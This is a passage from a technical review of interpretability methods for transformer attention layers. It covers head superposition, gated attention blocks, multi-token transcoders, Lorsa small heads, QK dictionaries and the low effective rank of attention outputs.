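The terms with $k = l$ are the five correct behaviours. In the other terms, one behaviour's attention pattern moves information that belongs to a different behaviour. These errors would disappear if the coefficient vectors were all at right angles to each other, but at most two vectors in a plane can be. If five vectors of length 1 are spread evenly, neighbours have a dot product of 0.31 and all other pairs have −0.81. The errors do little harm if the behaviours rarely attend to the same places and each OV matrix reads and writes only a few numbers.

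In the trained model, the arrangement of the coefficients looked much like the arrangements of features in Anthropic's earlier toy models of superposition. The researchers tended not to see signs of superposition when the OV matrices were dense.

This model concerns only how behaviours spread across heads. Its attention patterns are random inputs, so strong attention to one position gives no information about the vectors at other positions. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, by contrast, the tokens determine the attention, so attention to one token can rule out the presence of others.

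### Gated attention blocks

Gated attention blocks, designed in 2023, are meant to remove such overlap. Each head has a second set of query and key vectors. Their dot product, limited to between 0 and 1, acts as a gate that multiplies the head's attention weight. Researchers train the block to reproduce the output of an existing attention layer, using twice as many heads and a penalty when several heads open their gates for the same pair of positions.

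The gated block was tested on one-layer models that had learned OV-incoherent skip-trigrams, in which the same source token requires different answers at different destinations. In one model, four heads handled five rules. Four of the rules each depended on a single head, while the fifth depended on all four. In the gated block, every rule had its own head, and removing any of the other heads left the answer unchanged. The method works within a single layer, and the tests covered only toy models.

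A gated block can also reproduce a layer's outputs without using the same algorithm. In Anthropic's two-head model from July 2023, one head cancels the other's prediction if the token 0 is absent, so the model relies on information carried by which token a head selects. A gated block could give the same answers with a separate head for each rule, each attending directly to the 0. That block would be easier to interpret but would hide how the original model uses the absence of a token. Any method that trains a replacement for an attention layer could hide the original algorithm in this way.

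### Multi-token transcoders

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the same vector. Ordinary transcoders work on one position at a time. Jermyn and colleagues developed multi-token transcoders to extend this method to attention. These learn both what information to move between positions and which heads should move it.

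For each feature, an encoder reads the residual stream at every source position and computes an activation there. A head-loading vector combines the attention patterns of the layer's heads into a single pattern, which moves the activations to the destination. A decoder then writes a fixed direction, scaled by the amount that arrives. If $u_j$ is the feature's activation at source $j$, $\ell_h$ its loading on head $h$ and $d$ its decoder direction, the feature writes

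$$d \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h \ell_h\, a^h_{ij}\Big)\, u_j .$$

The sum in brackets has the same form as effective attention, with the loadings as the multipliers. An additional pattern, in which each position attends only to itself, lets the transcoder imitate MLP computation too.

In the film example, the transcoder would show that the feature has an activation of 1 at "good" in both sentences, but that 0.92 arrives at "so" in one and 0.02 in the other. The drop shows that attention went elsewhere. An SAE on values would show only the activation at "good", and an SAE on outputs would show only the amount that arrives at "so". But the transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it cannot explain why "not" received more attention.

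Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on the 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s, or the first break in a repetitive code pattern. Whether a 2 is surprising depends on the numbers around it, so attention to it carries information about the rest of the list. The dictionary does not show whether the heads find the 2 by comparing scores or because an earlier layer has marked it.

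Some features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single softmax head can do. The researchers don't know what these features are for, but suggest they may detect changes from one token to the next.

The researchers also thought features might fall into two groups. Skip-trigrams need to move only one dimension of information, while induction needs to move many because it can copy any token. A transcoder feature moves only one dimension, so a behaviour that moves many should appear as a large cluster of features with similar head loadings. They found such clusters, including several for induction, but the cluster sizes formed a continuous range instead of two groups. SAEs on value vectors from two layers gave the same result.

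### Features tied to one head

To test for superposition across heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version of the transcoder in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features as the original. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers consider these results moderate evidence for attention superposition.

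The comparison may exaggerate the effect, since the restricted version could be harder to train. A feature that keeps only its strongest head may receive little training signal about whether another head would be better, so it could get stuck with a poor choice.

Redundant heads are another possible explanation. The induction features in the unrestricted transcoder rely mainly on several known induction heads. If three heads copy the same token and each writes part of the total output, a dictionary that ties features to single heads would need three features where an unrestricted dictionary needs one. The copying would be spread across heads, but it would not count as superposition in Chan's strict sense because the layer would have no more behaviours than heads.

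### Whether where and what belong together

If training tunes a value vector to the situations in which a head selects it, a dictionary should do better when it jointly learns what information the head moves and how the head moves it. Jermyn and colleagues made two comparisons to test whether these are coupled.

In the first comparison, the researchers trained ordinary SAE features without information about attention, then moved each feature through whichever head moved it most in a given text. The multi-token transcoder's features looked somewhat cleaner, which they took as weak evidence of coupling. The comparison wasn't entirely even. Limiting each SAE feature to one head at a time favoured the transcoder, but letting that head change from text to text favoured the SAE.

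In the second, more controlled comparison, the researchers trained an SAE and a single-head transcoder together, but only the SAE's training could change their shared encoder. The transcoder therefore had to use features chosen to describe vectors rather than how attention moves them. It did slightly better than an ordinary single-head transcoder when very few features were active and the error was high. Otherwise, it was about as good or substantially worse, and many of its features attended too broadly or had several unrelated meanings. Both transcoders used one head per feature, so the difference cannot be due to features being spread across heads.

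This is stronger evidence that where a head attends and what it moves are coupled, and it suggests that researchers should include the attention pattern when they fit dictionaries. But the two can be coupled even if the head's choice of token carries no information about the rest of the text, as could happen in a head that attends to names and copies them.

The coupling results are therefore only indirect evidence about information from selection, and the single-head and two-layer comparisons cover only how features spread across heads and layers. The absence rules that Friedman and colleagues found are closer to direct evidence than the other dictionary results, but they combine the effect of losing attention to a competing token with the effect of what that token itself writes.

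Jermyn and colleagues describe all of this work as preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

### Thousands of one-dimensional heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which learns its own attention patterns, whereas a multi-token transcoder can only combine existing ones. Lorsa replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads. Each small head reads a single number from a source vector and writes in a single direction, and only the most active heads contribute at each position. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 heads in each layer, with 64 active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the 32 in each layer, with 128 active at a time.

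Jermyn and colleagues had tried a similar replacement layer. They found small heads for particular skip-trigrams and for what looked like induction, but the results were messy, and they suspected their training setup was the cause.

Lorsa finds detailed versions of known behaviours, such as a head that performs induction only for the word "you". It also finds arithmetic heads whose partial descriptions can together identify a number. When Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", three small heads carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. The heads in the pair model also combine partial information, but theirs includes which tokens are absent, while the arithmetic heads convey properties of the number they attend to.

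Each small head applies softmax to its own scores, so the softmax bound holds for it, and a researcher could use its QK circuit to work out which tokens would draw its attention away. This makes Lorsa better suited to finding information from selection than a dictionary that only inherits weights. But the bound applies to the replacement's scores, so what a small head's attention rules out may differ from what the original heads' attention rules out.

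In Pythia-160M, Lorsa's small heads share QK circuits in groups of 64, so heads in the same group have the same attention pattern but move different information. Sharing keeps the number of parameters manageable, because shrinking the queries and keys below their original length greatly reduced accuracy. Lorsa left 12.4 per cent of the output's variance unexplained with the original model's QK circuits fixed, and 11.2 per cent when training could adjust them, so learning new attention patterns helped only slightly.

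Lorsa provides a second estimate of how far behaviours spread across heads, and it suggests that many stay mainly within one. The paper's appendix counts how many original heads are needed to account for 90 per cent of each small head's output. In Pythia-160M, one original head is enough for about half of the small heads, two for a quarter, and three or more for the rest. The main text puts the share that spreads over several heads lower, at about 25 per cent.

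In automated tests, Lorsa's heads were about as interpretable as SAE features, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties. In the ICLR conference version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report induction heads that work on characters within tokens. But Lorsa covers one layer at a time, and most of its small heads are never active. Its errors also correlate with those of SAEs trained on the same layer, so the two methods may miss some of the same information.

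### Explaining the attention pattern

Many methods for tracing circuits hold attention fixed. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) treats the attention scores as given and traces only what passes through the OV circuits. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out how features affect where heads attend. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders have the same limitation, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). In the negated film sentence, such a method could trace whatever "not" writes at "so" but would miss that "not" reduces the weight on "good" from 0.92 to 0.02.

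Dictionaries trained to reproduce attention patterns must represent this effect. Without a feature for "not", they would predict a weight of 0.92 on "good" in both sentences and be badly wrong in one of them. Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn matched pairs of query and key features whose combined scores, after softmax, reproduce a head's attention. With the simplest kind of pair, they struggled to match the patterns closely using a reasonable number of active features. However many pairs they allowed, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Some were specific, such as induction on surnames or on syllables that start with C or K.

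*Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary* trains one dictionary for queries and another for keys, and reconstructs only the parts of the queries and keys that most affect the attention pattern. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) takes candidate features directly from the QK matrix instead of training a dictionary.

Lorsa's developers have since combined it with transcoders for MLP layers, so that attention and MLPs both have learned features. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a page on the feature-exploration website Neuronpedia, offers this combination for Qwen3-1.7B. For each small attention head, it lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention. These lists help explain why a head attended to a given position, but like QK attribution, they can miss the reason when it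 is a low score at another position.

### Attention outputs with few dimensions

Any dictionary for attention outputs also has to deal with their geometry. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that these outputs vary mostly within a limited part of the residual stream. They measured this with effective rank, which takes the singular values of a large set of activations (roughly, how much the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions), divides each by their total to get shares $p_k$, and computes

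$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, although the activations still have four dimensions.

Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60 per cent of their dimensions, compared with about 90 per cent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The difference appeared across layers, datasets and several model families. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39 per cent of the attention output's dimensions were enough to recover 99 per cent of its contribution to the model's predictions. For MLP outputs, it took about 95 per cent of the dimensions.

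Much of the compression comes from $W_O$, the matrix that maps the heads' results back to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues suggest that overlap between heads contributes, because heads that write to the same directions cover fewer dimensions in total.

This is a problem for SAEs, which usually start training with features in random directions. If the data barely vary along a feature's direction, the feature may never become active. Such dead features were most common where the effective rank was lowest. In an SAE with a million features trained on an attention output of Llama-3.1-8B, 87 per cent were dead. Starting the features within the directions where the data vary most and using a different optimiser reduced this to less than 1 per cent. The new starting directions also helped with replacement models, the category that includes Lorsa.

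Dead features make dictionaries harder to compare, because two of the same nominal size may have very different numbers of usable features. This may be less of a problem for Anthropic's multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn and colleagues trained with an extra penalty to keep features from dying.

A low effective rank is not evidence against information from selection, because that information doesn't require extra dimensions. In the film example, the head writes in the same direction for "good" with or without "not", and only the length of the vector changes.
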